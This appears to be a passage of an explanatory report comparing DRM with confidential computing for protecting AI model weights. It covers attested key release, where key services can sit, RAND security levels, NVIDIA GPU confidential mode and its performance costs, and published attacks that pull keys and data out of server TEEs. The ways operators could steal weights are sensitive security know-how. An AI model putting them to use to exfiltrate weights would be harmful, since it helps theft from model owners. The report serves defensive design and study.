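In October 2018 the US Copyright Office and the Library of Congress widened the exemptions for security research, but legal risk still influences how researchers work. Zhao tested the Widevine flaw with a freely available film, partly to avoid legal trouble over the Netflix and HBO apps. Van Schaik and colleagues consulted the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, before publishing.

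DRM companies reply that researchers should report flaws privately so that vendors can fix them first. Microsoft asked Security Explorations to use its normal reporting process, which might have earned the lab a reward. The lab refused because it wanted a commercial agreement and objected to terms it could not negotiate. It later gave Microsoft the complete research two weeks before publishing a technical description.

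### Control over purchased devices and discs

DRM also makes owners run software that works against some of their wishes. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security engineer, opens his textbook's chapter *Copyright and DRM* with the activist John Gilmore's remark that PC owners should be glad their machines are insecure, because this lets them install whatever they want.

In 2005 Sony BMG sold music CDs that installed hidden DRM software on customers' computers without their consent. *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode* (Halderman and Felten, 2006) found that the two DRM systems used on these CDs exposed users to serious security and privacy risks. Customers sued, and Sony BMG recalled millions of discs.

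Device owners cannot inspect the code inside a TEE, even though a TEE doesn't need to hide software in the operating system. Ruytenberg and colleagues point out that the GPU that runs PlayReady's protected code can also read the rest of the computer's memory. A flaw in that code could therefore put the owner's data at risk as well as the film.

Ultra HD Blu-ray buyers also depend on decisions by a chip maker with which they have no agreement. Once Intel dropped SGX, people who replaced their computers could no longer play their discs on the new ones, even with a licensed copy of PowerDVD. Streaming customers face a similar risk. Sky warns in its terms that if PlayReady fails to protect films, content owners may require Sky to restrict what it delivers to particular devices or PC software.

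Rights holders respond that viewers benefit from the hardware too, because studios would not offer 4K films or early home releases without strong protection. Disc owners can also use a dedicated Blu-ray player, which does not need SGX. That is a reasonable option for someone choosing what to buy, but people who bought discs for their PC have to pay for another device to keep watching them.

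## Releasing encrypted model weights only to approved servers

An AI company can give its model to a customer in encrypted form and release the key only to a server that passes remote attestation. CyberLink used this method, called attested key release, for its disc keys. The AI company's customer owns the server but should never be able to read the model's weights.

AI developers usually protect their best models by running them in the cloud and selling access. Many business customers would rather process their data on machines they control, which NVIDIA says also makes the cost of heavy use easier to predict. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* calls the conflict between model owners, customers and operators a "Trust Dilemma". The company has published a reference architecture (a standard design to build from) that places a proprietary model in a confidential virtual machine near the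 customer's data. According to NVIDIA, the model's owner controls the encrypted model and its keys, while the customer controls the inputs and outputs.

The owner also needs a key service, which stores the keys. Its key broker checks the result of each attestation and releases or withholds a key.

### Envelope encryption

Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, or two bytes. The weight file W then takes up 140 gigabytes:

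70 × 10^9 × 2 bytes = 140 × 10^9 bytes

The owner generates a random 32-byte data key, K, and encrypts the weights with it. The owner then encrypts K with a second key, M, which stays in the key service:

encrypted weights = Enc(K, W)

wrapped key = Enc(M, K)

Engineers call this envelope encryption. The encrypted weights and the wrapped key can be stored together in ordinary cloud storage, because neither is useful without M. The owner therefore has to guard only 32 bytes closely, instead of 140 gigabytes. To replace M, the owner only has to wrap K again, without changing the large file. But if K itself leaks, replacing M does not help, because K still decrypts every existing copy of the encrypted file.

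The file is too large to encrypt as a single message with AES-GCM, a common method that also detects changes to the encrypted data. AES-GCM can handle about 69 gigabytes per message, so the owner would have to split the file into at least three pieces. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that model weights can exceed the amount of data a cipher can safely encrypt.

Encrypted weights still need some protection, because a thief can store them and wait for a leaked key or a breakthrough in code-breaking. This strategy is called "harvest now, decrypt later". The weakest point may be the public-key encryption that protects K when it is later sent to the server, since a thief could record that exchange and decrypt it with a future quantum computer.

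### From the release policy to a running model

In the first step of NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the model's owner builds and signs the virtual machine image, encrypts the model and writes a release policy. The policy lists the approved software measurements and the required hardware state. An operator who could edit the policy could add a modified image to the list, so the policy has to be stored where the operator cannot edit it.

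The operator gets a copy of the image and can inspect it, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic program that loads and runs models and contains no secrets of its own. The same image can then serve many models and rarely needs to change, so there are fewer versions to audit.

The operator sets up the firmware, assigns the GPUs and starts the confidential virtual machine. A dishonest operator could modify the machine's image to copy the weights to a disk, but this would change the image's measurement. The operator could also start the approved image in debug mode, which would expose its memory, or leave the GPUs' protection switched off. The attestation evidence records both settings.

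The verifier sends a fresh nonce, and a program in the virtual machine collects reports from the processor and GPU and measurements of the software. The nonce stops the operator from replaying old reports, and a temporary public key in the signed evidence makes relayed reports useless.

**Verification.** The verifier compares the evidence with the reference values and the policy. It rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware, unapproved GPU states and certificates that the chip maker has revoked. An operator with outdated hardware could block the connection to the chip maker's revocation list, hoping the verifier would skip the check. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* therefore calls for a system that fails closed, meaning it withholds the key whenever something does not match. CyberLink, by contrast, sent keys to computers that Intel had marked as out of date. The drawback of failing closed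 is that a fault in the verifier can stop an honest customer's server from starting.

**Key release.** The virtual machine sends the wrapped key to the key service. If the key broker accepts the verifier's result, the service unwraps K with M, encrypts K with the temporary public key and sends the encrypted key back. This traffic passes through the host, which can delay or delete it but cannot read K.

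The operator could also impersonate the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe such interception as potentially devastating if the virtual machine fails to check certificates properly. The operator could supply a different model's key, or send malformed replies that exploit a bug in the code that reads them. The approved image must therefore contain the information needed to recognize the real service.

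The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside protected memory before it accepts requests. If the operator has altered the encrypted file, AES-GCM detects the change and decryption fails. NVIDIA requires the program to keep model keys out of any storage that the host can read, such as an ordinary disk or log, because the host could use them to decrypt the weights.

Once the weights are loaded, the operator's best chance of obtaining them is a flaw in the approved program. An attacker who exploits one with a crafted prompt or network message may be able to run code inside the TEE. To reduce this risk, Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty base image and adding only the libraries the program needs, although AI software usually needs a great many.

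They also advise owners to log every use of the key service. For particularly dangerous models, the owner can keep the service disconnected except when a server has to load the weights. This gives an attacker with a stolen password less time to use it and makes unexpected requests easier to notice.

### Where to keep the key service

An attacker who controls the key service does not need to break the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for it:

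| Location | Who could steal the key or use it without permission | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's account with the cloud provider that runs the model | The cloud provider, or anyone who takes over an administrator's account | The owner has to trust the company that the TEE was meant to exclude |
| The owner's own machine, elsewhere | The owner's staff, or intruders on that machine | The owner has to build a secure key service and connect to it over an outside network |
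| Inside the TEE | Someone who breaks the TEE or finds a flaw in the key service's code | The service is hard to build, and the TEE may lack permanent storage |

The first option is the most convenient, because some cloud providers' key services can already check attestation evidence. But an intruder who takes over the owner's administrator account at Amazon Web Services can find the encrypted weights in storage, edit the policy to allow decryption from an ordinary machine, and decrypt the model. The intruder doesn't need to extract the key from Amazon's key service or break the TEE.

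A separate machine under the owner's control removes the cloud provider and its accounts from this list. It suits an owner who mainly distrusts the customer or the cloud operator. However, checking attestation evidence is hard to program correctly, and a mistake could let a malicious image pass. The owner's employees also remain a risk.

With the third option, the key is generated inside the TEE and never leaves it, so the owner cannot encrypt the weights in advance at its own office. The owner must either send the weights through a secure channel to the TEE, which encrypts them for storage, or prepare them in another TEE. Some TEEs have no permanent storage for the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping a TEE running at all times with the key in its encrypted memory, but a power failure would then destroy the key.

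In NVIDIA's design, the model's owner uploads the key and the policy to an on-premises key-management system. A customer who runs that system may be able to obtain the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that software rules alone do not protect a key on a machine that another party controls.

### RAND's security levels

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 specialists and defined five security levels for model weights, based on the attackers each should stop. Level 3 covers criminal groups and disloyal employees. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, the kind that the top nations can carry out more than a hundred times a year. Level 5 should stop most of the few operations that the most capable states prioritize most.

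Confidential computing, the industry's name for using TEEs to protect data in use, first appears at level 4. RAND attaches three conditions:

- The TEE resists physical attacks.
- It generates the key that encrypts the weights, and it alone stores that key.
- It runs only signed code that auditors have approved in advance, and this code outputs nothing except the model's response.

As Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out, the second condition effectively requires the key service to be in the third location. A system that releases the key from a separate machine may be well designed, but it does not meet RAND's level 4. RAND also noted that the GPU TEEs of 2024 lacked physical protection, so they failed the first condition.

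Level 4 requires much more than a TEE. There must be four independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. The weights must be in a separate, guarded setup, and RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet its storage rules. A TEE in a customer's ordinary server room would not meet them either.

Another level 4 measure limits how much data can leave the setup. RAND's example is a hardware-enforced limit of 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. For the 140-gigabyte model, that would be seven gigabytes a year, or about 222 bytes a second. Stealing the weights at that rate would take many years, but a 32-byte key could get out in about a seventh of a second, and a thief who already had the encrypted file could then decrypt it. This is a good reason for RAND's rule that the key must never leave the TEE, and for restricting access to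 the encrypted file.

For level 5, RAND proposes either a completely isolated network or a new kind of hardware security module. The module would store the weights themselves, not just their key, inside a tamperproof case. Its circuits would allow only inference (running the model to get answers) and limited fine-tuning (further training on new data). RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve level 5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

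Some of the specialists thought that the level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. But the specialists overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, even though it was not yet ready for production.

Other guidance is less demanding. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists controls for deployed weights that include access restrictions, encryption at rest and in transit, and hardware-based encryption at rest. A company could apply all of these and still have the weights unencrypted in ordinary memory whenever the model runs.

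### The Weight Custody Manifest

An owner with many customers would have to agree on policies and evidence with each one. In September 2026 the confidential computing company OPAQUE released an open format for this, the Weight Custody Manifest. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique says the format protects the model from the customer (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

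The manifest is a file that identifies a set of weights and states the conditions for unlocking them, including the approved measurements of the serving software and the evidence the hardware must provide. The model's builder and a custodian, who runs the key service, both sign it. Siddique explains in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that the key broker must also be configured in advance to accept only a specific manifest. Otherwise, an attacker could write a manifest with looser conditions, sign it with their own keys and submit it with a key request.

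The exchange follows the same steps as in NVIDIA's design. OPAQUE also published a software kit and 91 test cases, which cover the manifest's signatures, the release decision, the behaviour of the running server, and models derived from other models. In one public example, the broker releases a key to a server with the approved measurement and refuses a server with a different one. Siddique ran this example for the Agentic AI Foundation article, and it worked as intended. All 91 tests also passed when he ran them.

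The tests check the program's logic but not the security of any hardware, so a builder has to test separately whether a particular server is safe. They use synthetic certificates and do not cover the cryptographic verification of a GPU's evidence. The introductory example runs the broker and the server in a single ordinary Python process with a placeholder key, so it does not encrypt a real model or isolate anything. Siddique describes the tests as a self-test, not an independent certification.

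OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. This is better evidence that the format works with real chips, although it comes from the company that wrote the format. Even on real hardware, a broker cannot tell a genuine signature from one an attacker made with an attestation key extracted from a chip.

### Who has deployed it

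The same hardware can protect a customer's data from the AI company or the company's model from the customer, and announcements often call both "confidential AI". The two uses differ in who holds the key and who checks the server's attestation. To protect data, the customer checks it before sending a prompt, whereas to protect weights, the model's owner checks it before sending the model key.

Cohere's service belongs mainly to the first group. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that since September 2026 customers have been able to run Cohere's models in confidential virtual machines with protected GPUs. The customer encrypts the prompt, only the TEE decrypts it, and the customer gets an attestation report with the answer. The TEE may also hide Cohere's weights from the cloud provider while the model is running, but Cohere doesn't market the service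 for that purpose.

The clearest public cases of weight protection come from NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, and both involve customers' premises:

| Developer | Partner | What they protect, according to NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Dell | Proprietary model weights and business data, on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs |
| Deepgram | Fortanix | The weights of voice models, and audio recordings, in regulated industries |

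These descriptions come from NVIDIA, which makes the chips used in the products. They show that at least two AI developers have adopted the method, but not how many servers use it or how well it has resisted attack. NVIDIA also lists Apple's Private Cloud Compute as a user of its technology, but that system exists to protect Apple users' data.

Anthropic helped write the most detailed public design for weight protection, which describes principles rather than a working product. The two example projects it cites, one on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and one on NVIDIA's H100, protect users' data. Attested key release for weights therefore appears to be in early commercial use, while many more services use TEEs to protect customers' data.

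### Comparison with a film license

Both a film license and attested key release send a short key to a machine that someone else owns, after a server has approved that machine. The details differ in ways that mostly favour the model's owner:

| | Film license | Attested key release for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted file | On a delivery network, open to any viewer | In storage that the host can read |
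| What the server checks | The viewer's account and the device's certificate | Fresh measurements of the software and the state of the hardware |
| Who receives the same key | Usually every viewer of that version | One customer, if the owner encrypts a separate copy for each |
| Number of machines | Up to billions | Few enough for the owner to approve individually |
| Where the plaintext goes | To a screen | Nowhere outside the TEE; only the model's outputs leave |
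| Who enforces the time limit | The DRM module | The serving program |
| Effect of a successful theft | A perfect copy of the film | A perfect copy of the weights |

An AI company can require recent servers and current firmware because it has fewer customers than a streaming service and they pay much more, whereas a streaming service would lose subscribers if it stopped supporting old phones. Using a separate key for each customer limits what a stolen key can open, but every customer's copy contains the same model, so anyone who decrypts one copy has the weights.

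Revocation is easiest before the key leaves the key service. The owner removes a server or a software version from the policy, and the broker refuses the next request. Revocation matters most after someone finds a flaw in an old version of the serving program. If the policy still lists that version, an operator can start it, pass attestation and use the flaw to steal the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack.

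A server that has loaded the model doesn't need to contact the key service again until it restarts, so it can keep answering requests for months after the owner has cancelled the contract. If the program sealed a copy of the key to speed up restarts, as PowerDVD did with its disc keys, the server wouldn't need to contact the key service even after a restart.

The Weight Custody Manifest requires the server to renew its authorization at regular intervals. If the authorization lapses, the program must stop serving the model and wipe the key. Blocking the renewal messages only makes the authorization lapse sooner. FairPlay's leases limit streaming in much the same way.

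This works as long as the TEE is intact and the approved program follows the rule. The program needs a reliable clock, as it would for a film rental. It also has to erase the weights and every copy of the key from processor and GPU memory. Siddique warns that changing a status value in Python does not show that a real server has erased its memory.

Once an attacker has copied the plaintext weights to another machine, revocation can't disable that copy. The owner can cut off the customer, go to court and stop further releases, but the stolen model will still run because it doesn't need to contact the key service. The same is true of a film that someone has already decrypted.

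### Concentration of power and open access

Locked models leave customers dependent on other companies. A customer who owns the server still needs the model owner's permission to start the model and the chip maker's certificates to pass attestation. The customer also cannot inspect the weights, modify them freely or keep using them after the owner withdraws permission. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan of the AI company Reflection compares this kind of dependence to renting and reports that three providers account for about 88 percent of US businesses' production use of AI through online interfaces.

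The problem may be worse in poorer countries. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, with GPUs available in 30 of them. In many other countries, a model that anyone can download is one of the few ways to build AI services without depending on a foreign provider. Gomes argues that restricting such models without offering an alternative would increase this dependence and push users towards unsupervised channels.

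Supporters can reply that attested key release mostly applies to models that their owners would otherwise keep in their own data centres. A hospital barred from sending its records abroad could run such a model on its own premises, which an online service does not allow. The method also does not restrict models that are already public, and RAND notes that securing particular copies of a model that anyone can download has no value. Supporters of protecting some models' weights need not favour banning open models. Anthropic and NVIDIA, which both promote confidential computing, opposed blanket bans on open-weight models in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

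Gomes proposes using TEEs and chip-level attestation to make open models safer. Developers could distribute weights widely while the hardware checked how people used them. An international institution with a role like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency would help govern the system. This would take some decisions away from individual AI companies but make everyone more dependent on the hardware.

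The reply is therefore more convincing about access than about chip makers' power. Encrypting weights can widen access to closed models, provided that companies do not start encrypting models they would otherwise have released openly. But if a chip maker revokes a product's certificates or stops supporting its TEE, paying customers can be left with an encrypted file they cannot open, much as happened to owners of Ultra HD discs when Intel removed SGX.

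Open formats and common standards help somewhat. NVIDIA accepts any combination of components that produces equivalent evidence and enforces equivalent rules, and the Weight Custody Manifest works with both AMD and Intel processors. An owner can approve several makers' chips so that no single company can shut a customer out, but an attacker then has to break only the weakest approved platform to get the weights.

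## Extending protection from the processor to the GPU

A confidential virtual machine protects decrypted weights only while they are in the processor or its memory. When a model runs on a GPU, its weights, the users' prompts and the model's answers have to cross PCIe, the standard link between a processor and its expansion cards. The host can watch this link. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of NVIDIA's GPU protection by Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), reports that earlier researchers could reconstruct AI models by recording traffic on memory and PCIe links.

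The GPU also needs protection, because on an ordinary server the host's administrator can read the GPU's memory and change its settings. An attacker can also gain access through debugging features such as memory dumps and performance counters.

### Ways to include a GPU

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two designs for a GPU that has its own TEE. In the simpler one, only the GPU can obtain the decryption key. The processor passes on encrypted data that it cannot read, so the programs on the host don't need a TEE. The drawback is that all code that handles readable data has to run on the GPU.

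The other design uses two TEEs. The processor's TEE decrypts the data, re-encrypts it with a key it shares with the GPU, and sends it across the link. The GPU's TEE then decrypts it. Ordinary software on the processor can prepare the prompts, but the owner has to check and trust both TEEs.

A GPU without its own TEE can be attached to the processor's TEE. The processor or the hypervisor then allows only that TEE to use the GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is "not airtight", because data travel unencrypted between the processor and the GPU and some side-channel attacks may still work. The GPU also needs other protections, such as isolation between its programs and a way to switch off debugging.

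NVIDIA chose the design with two TEEs. Its confidential mode works only with a confidential virtual machine, such as one protected by AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX. An attacker who breaks into the virtual machine can therefore get the weights without attacking the GPU.

### NVIDIA's confidential mode

NVIDIA introduced this mode with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but published few details. Gu and colleagues worked out much of the design by reading the company's patents and intercepting messages between its software and an H100.

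**GPU attestation.** NVIDIA builds a unique secret into each GPU during manufacture. At startup, the GPU checks its firmware's signatures and derives an attestation key from the secret and measurements of the firmware. It uses this key to sign a report containing 64 measurement records. A verifier in the confidential virtual machine checks the report against NVIDIA's certificates and reference values, much as it would check a processor's report. If the report passes, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state.

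To set up encrypted communication, the virtual machine's GPU driver and a controller on the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive keys from it (44 on an H100). Different keys protect different kinds of traffic, and the main data channels use a separate key for each direction. Each of these channels has a counter that changes with every message, so the GPU rejects replayed messages.

The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the two exchange data through staging buffers, areas of memory that the host can also read. To load weights, the virtual machine encrypts them in pieces and puts each piece in a staging buffer. The GPU fetches the piece, checks that nobody has changed it, and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. The GPU sends answers back the same way.

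Data in the GPU's protected memory are in plaintext, although *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes the weights as encrypted there too. Gu and colleagues explain that a hardware firewall protects the data instead. The memory chips are inside the GPU's package, which makes them much harder to tap than a server's ordinary memory, but NVIDIA does not promise to stop an attacker who opens the package.

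Gu and colleagues tested another part of the firewall by reading the H100's control registers from the host. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the fields returned zero, but 1,042 still returned nonzero values. NVIDIA has not explained what most of these registers do.

The GPU's confidential mode disables the tools that record what each GPU program is doing, and it restricts precise timers because they could reveal protected data. Engineers have to look for performance problems from the virtual machine instead.

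The encrypted channel also leaks some information. Gu and colleagues found that the host could see details about the command queue and might be able to make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands. The time some transfers took also gave clues about their size. The researchers reported these problems to NVIDIA, but they could not fully examine the transfer of weights because the part of NVIDIA's software that handles it is closed source.

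### Links between GPUs

A model that is too large for one GPU has to be split across several, which exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs. The first software for the H100 let a confidential virtual machine use only one GPU. NVIDIA later added Protected PCIe, a mode that gives one virtual machine eight Hopper GPUs and the four switches that connect them. This mode encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs but leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted to save time. Other tenants cannot use the same links, but someone with physical access might be able to tap them.

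The next generation, Blackwell, also encrypts NVLink. The operator of a server with eight B300 GPUs can divide them into groups of one, two, four or eight and give each group to a different tenant. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) ran two tenants side by side, and each could see only its own pair of GPUs. Data moved between the GPUs in a pair at 510 gigabytes per second. However, the host's software sets up the NVLink switches, and the attestation reports do not cover this software or its routing tables, so tenants must trust the operator to configure the switches correctly.

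Confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and a network card, so data bound for another server must pass through the processors at both ends. This particularly affects models too large for one server.

NVIDIA calls the Rubin architecture its third generation of confidential computing. According to VentureBeat, the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack-sized system, encrypts every bus in the rack.

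### Measured slowdowns

In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that most typical requests lost less than 7% of their speed and that the largest model lost almost none on an H100. However, answers took longer to begin, and with Llama 3.1 8B the time to the first token rose by 19%.

Zhu and colleagues also concluded that longer sequences reduce the performance loss, but the effect was small over the lengths they tested. For Llama 3.1 8B on the H100, the loss fell from 7.2% for sequences of up to 100 tokens to 6.7% for those of more than 500. For one model on the H200, the loss rose slightly with longer sequences.

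Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured larger losses in Google's cloud, equal to 15.0% and 17.5% of normal speed for two models. They report these losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference by the slower speed, while the other studies divide it by normal speed. The larger model's throughput also stopped rising at about 32 simultaneous requests, compared with 40 in normal mode. For similar servers, they suggest starting with 15% to 25% extra capacity.

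The table also includes results for Blackwell GPUs. The batch size is the number of requests that the GPU processes together. Servers usually adjust it as requests arrive, so most of the studies report the number of simultaneous requests instead.

| Study | Model | GPUs | Requests | Tokens in / out | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 1 H100 | Batch size 1 | Up to 1,500 in total | 6.9% |
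| Zhu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 1 H100 | Batch size set by the server | Varied | 3.2% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B, compressed to 4 bits | 1 H100 | Batch size 1 | Up to 1,500 in total | About 0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 1 H100 | 10 per second | Not reported | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3 30B-A3B | 1 H100 | 5 per second | Not reported | 17.5% |
| Yin and Wang | Qwen3.6 27B | 1 B300 | 128 at once | About 1,000 / 1,000 | 26% |
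| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen3 8B, standard software | 1 B200 | 64 at once | Not reported | 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen2.5 72B, modified software | 1 B200 | 1 to 32 at once | 1,024 / 256 | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 B200 | 32 at once | 1,024 / 256 | 14% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 B200 | 32 at once | 1,024 / 2,048 | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7 | 4 B200 | 32 at once | 1,024 / 2,048 | 1.5% |
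| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 B200 | 16 at once | 32,768 / 2,048 | None measurable |

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* advertises 98% of normal performance. That is realistic for a well-tuned server but not for every server running standard software. Both Blackwell studies come from companies that work on confidential computing. Yin and Wang also ran most of their B300 tests only once, so small differences in their results mean little.

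### Why the cost varies so much

Confidential mode hardly slows the GPU's calculations. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model, at 99.8% of its normal speed on a B300. Most of the added time comes from moving data and commands.

A model generates text one token at a time, and the processor sends the GPU a series of commands for each step. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode added about 12 microseconds to each command on a B200:

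extra time per step ≈ number of commands × 12 microseconds

With about 185 commands, this adds up to 2.2 milliseconds. The measured delay was almost the same on a real server running a 9-billion-parameter model with a batch size of 8. Each step took 6.8 milliseconds instead of 4.5, which cut throughput by a third. If a larger model or batch made the normal step last 22 milliseconds, the same delay would add only about 10%.

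The processor can avoid most of this delay by recording a whole step's commands once and replaying them as a single unit, called a CUDA graph. In a synthetic test, confidential mode was 2.4 times slower than normal mode when the commands were sent separately, but replaying them as one complete graph reduced the slowdown to 4%.

Normally, a server saves time by copying one step's output to the processor while the GPU works on the next step. Confidential mode adds another delay by making the server wait for the copy to finish, so the GPU is idle for longer. In Asad and Grunseid's test of Qwen3 8B, GPU utilization fell from 74% to 57%. Their modified software moves the waiting to a separate thread, so the rest of the server can keep working.

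The modified software accounts for much of the difference between 39% and under 1% in the table, but those two results also come from models of very different sizes. In a more direct comparison on one GPU, the modified software cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as in normal mode.

Yin and Wang found a different main cause on the B300. They attributed nearly all of the slowdown to about 1,100 small copies, each taking 1.4 milliseconds instead of 0.03. Turning off the overlap between steps recovered 57% of the lost speed, even though doing so slows an unprotected server. The two studies used different software, so operators have to measure their own servers before choosing a remedy.

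The relative slowdown can be larger on faster GPUs, because they shorten the calculations but not the delays on the link. With the same type of workload, Yin and Wang saw a performance loss of about 10% on the RTX Pro 6000, a slower Blackwell chip, and about 26% on the B300.

Encrypting NVLink adds overhead to every byte exchanged between GPUs. On four B200s, it reduced direct copy speed by 11% to 18% and made small writes take about four times as long. MiniMax-M2.7 lost more speed on short answers because processing the prompt requires large exchanges between GPUs, while generating each token requires only small ones. A long answer spreads the delay from processing the prompt over more tokens.

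The loss also depends on how an operator divides the model among GPUs. Splitting each layer across GPUs, known as tensor parallelism, makes them exchange results at every layer. When Asad and Grunseid split the attention layers of MiniMax-M2.7 this way, the loss grew from 9% with 4,000 input tokens to 14.5% with 32,000. When they ran Qwen3.5 397B without splitting its attention layers, the loss fell from 11% to 2% over the same range.

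GPUs exchange data frequently during training. On eight B200s with protection enabled, each training step took 11% to 13% longer in a standard 16-bit format or with a tuned mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Steps took 24% longer for one model in an 8-bit format, because the calculations were faster and communication took up a larger share of the time.

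### Loading and swapping models

The 70-billion-parameter model in the key-release example takes up 140 gigabytes. Yin and Wang measured sustained transfers to a B300 at 55.48 gigabytes per second in normal mode and 11.26 in confidential mode:

normal mode: 140 / 55.48 ≈ 2.5 seconds

confidential mode: 140 / 11.26 ≈ 12.4 seconds

Encryption would therefore add about 10 seconds. This estimate covers only the transfer to the GPU, and ordinary loading software can take far longer. In confidential mode, the default loader took 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, whose weight file is less than half that size. Yin and Wang cut this to 8.4 seconds, partly by opening several secure channels at once, because one channel cannot use the link's full capacity.

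An extra ten seconds of loading makes little difference on a server that loads one model and runs it for a week. But a server that loaded a different 140-gigabyte model every minute would lose about a sixth of its time. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, tested an H100 that repeatedly swapped models. Throughput was 45% to 70% higher in normal mode, so confidential mode reduced it by about 31% to 41%. They attribute the reduction mainly to encrypting and decrypting the models during loading.

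Moving cached data causes similar delays. A language model saves intermediate results in a key-value cache so it doesn't have to reprocess the earlier part of a conversation. When GPU memory runs short, a server can move some of this cache to the processor's memory and fetch it later. In one test of this on a B300, confidential mode raised the time to the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds. Turning off the overlap between steps cut it to 413 milliseconds, because the large transfers no longer competed with small ones for the same channel. Asad and Grunseid recommend keeping both the weights and the cache on the GPU.

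Trusted I/O could remove the staging buffers by letting the GPU read the virtual machine's private memory directly, with hardware at both ends encrypting the link. This requires support from the processor, the GPU and the operating system. Linux 6.19 added initial support for encrypting PCIe links in February 2026, but Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA's version 590 driver still used staging buffers on Hopper and Blackwell.

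## Attacks that take keys and data out of server TEEs

Researchers have extracted secrets from Intel SGX, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. Some attacks require only the privileges a host already has, and chip makers usually respond to these with updates. Others require physical access to the machine, and Intel and AMD generally do not promise to stop those.

### Attacks by a malicious host

A TEE shares its processor with untrusted software, and the host controls when the protected program runs, which memory it gets and which firmware the machine starts. Foreshadow, published in 2018, is the best-known early attack that exploits this sharing. Intel's processors sometimes calculated ahead with data that the running program had no right to read, which left measurable traces in the cache. Attackers could use these traces to read an SGX enclave and obtain the machine's attestation key. Intel issued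 updates, but CyberLink kept sending disc keys to computers without the updates.

AMD's 2020 design let the hypervisor read a virtual machine's encrypted memory and watch for repeated values. HyperTheft, a 2024 attack, extracted model weights from these patterns, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk. AMD has since added ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading the encrypted data.

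TDX already hid the encrypted data, but a hypervisor can still learn from timing. Intel acknowledges that one of TDX's cache protections can help an attacker see which 64-byte lines of memory a program uses. Programmers can prevent this leak by writing programs whose memory addresses never depend on secret data.

Other attacks change what a virtual machine does. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, list several against SEV-SNP. The attacker needs control of the host but no special equipment:

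| Attack | What it exploits | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| CacheWarp | A faulty processor instruction | Returns part of a virtual machine's state to an earlier version |
| EntrySign | A weak signature check on microcode, the processor's internal low-level code | Loads the attacker's own microcode |
| RMPocalypse | A gap in the setup of the reverse map table | Undermines the protection against changes to memory |
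| Fabricked | The routing of memory traffic during startup | Bypasses SEV-SNP's hardware protection |
| StackWarp | Poor coordination between threads on the same core | Redirects a program or corrupts its data |

AMD issued updates for these flaws. RMPocalypse affected EPYC processors from Zen 3 to Zen 5, according to Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020*. AMD says a virtual machine can confirm from its attestation report that the EntrySign fix is active. A model's owner can therefore refuse servers without it. In June 2026 AMD disclosed another flaw, which lets a hypervisor make the security coprocessor read outdated data from memory (Thomas-Krenn's *AMD Security Vulnerabilities* (2026)).

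BadAML, an attack published in 2025, works even when the launch measurement is correct. The host gives each virtual machine tables describing its hardware, and these tables can contain small programs that the virtual machine's kernel runs. The launch measurement does not cover the tables, so a host can use them to insert its own code. TDX can measure them, but Google's cloud does not publish signed reference values for customers to check those measurements against, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual.

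### The root secret of EPYC Milan

Shen and Qin extracted the secret from which a processor derives all its attestation keys. Their attack used only software and targeted EPYC Milan, the first EPYC generation with SEV-SNP.

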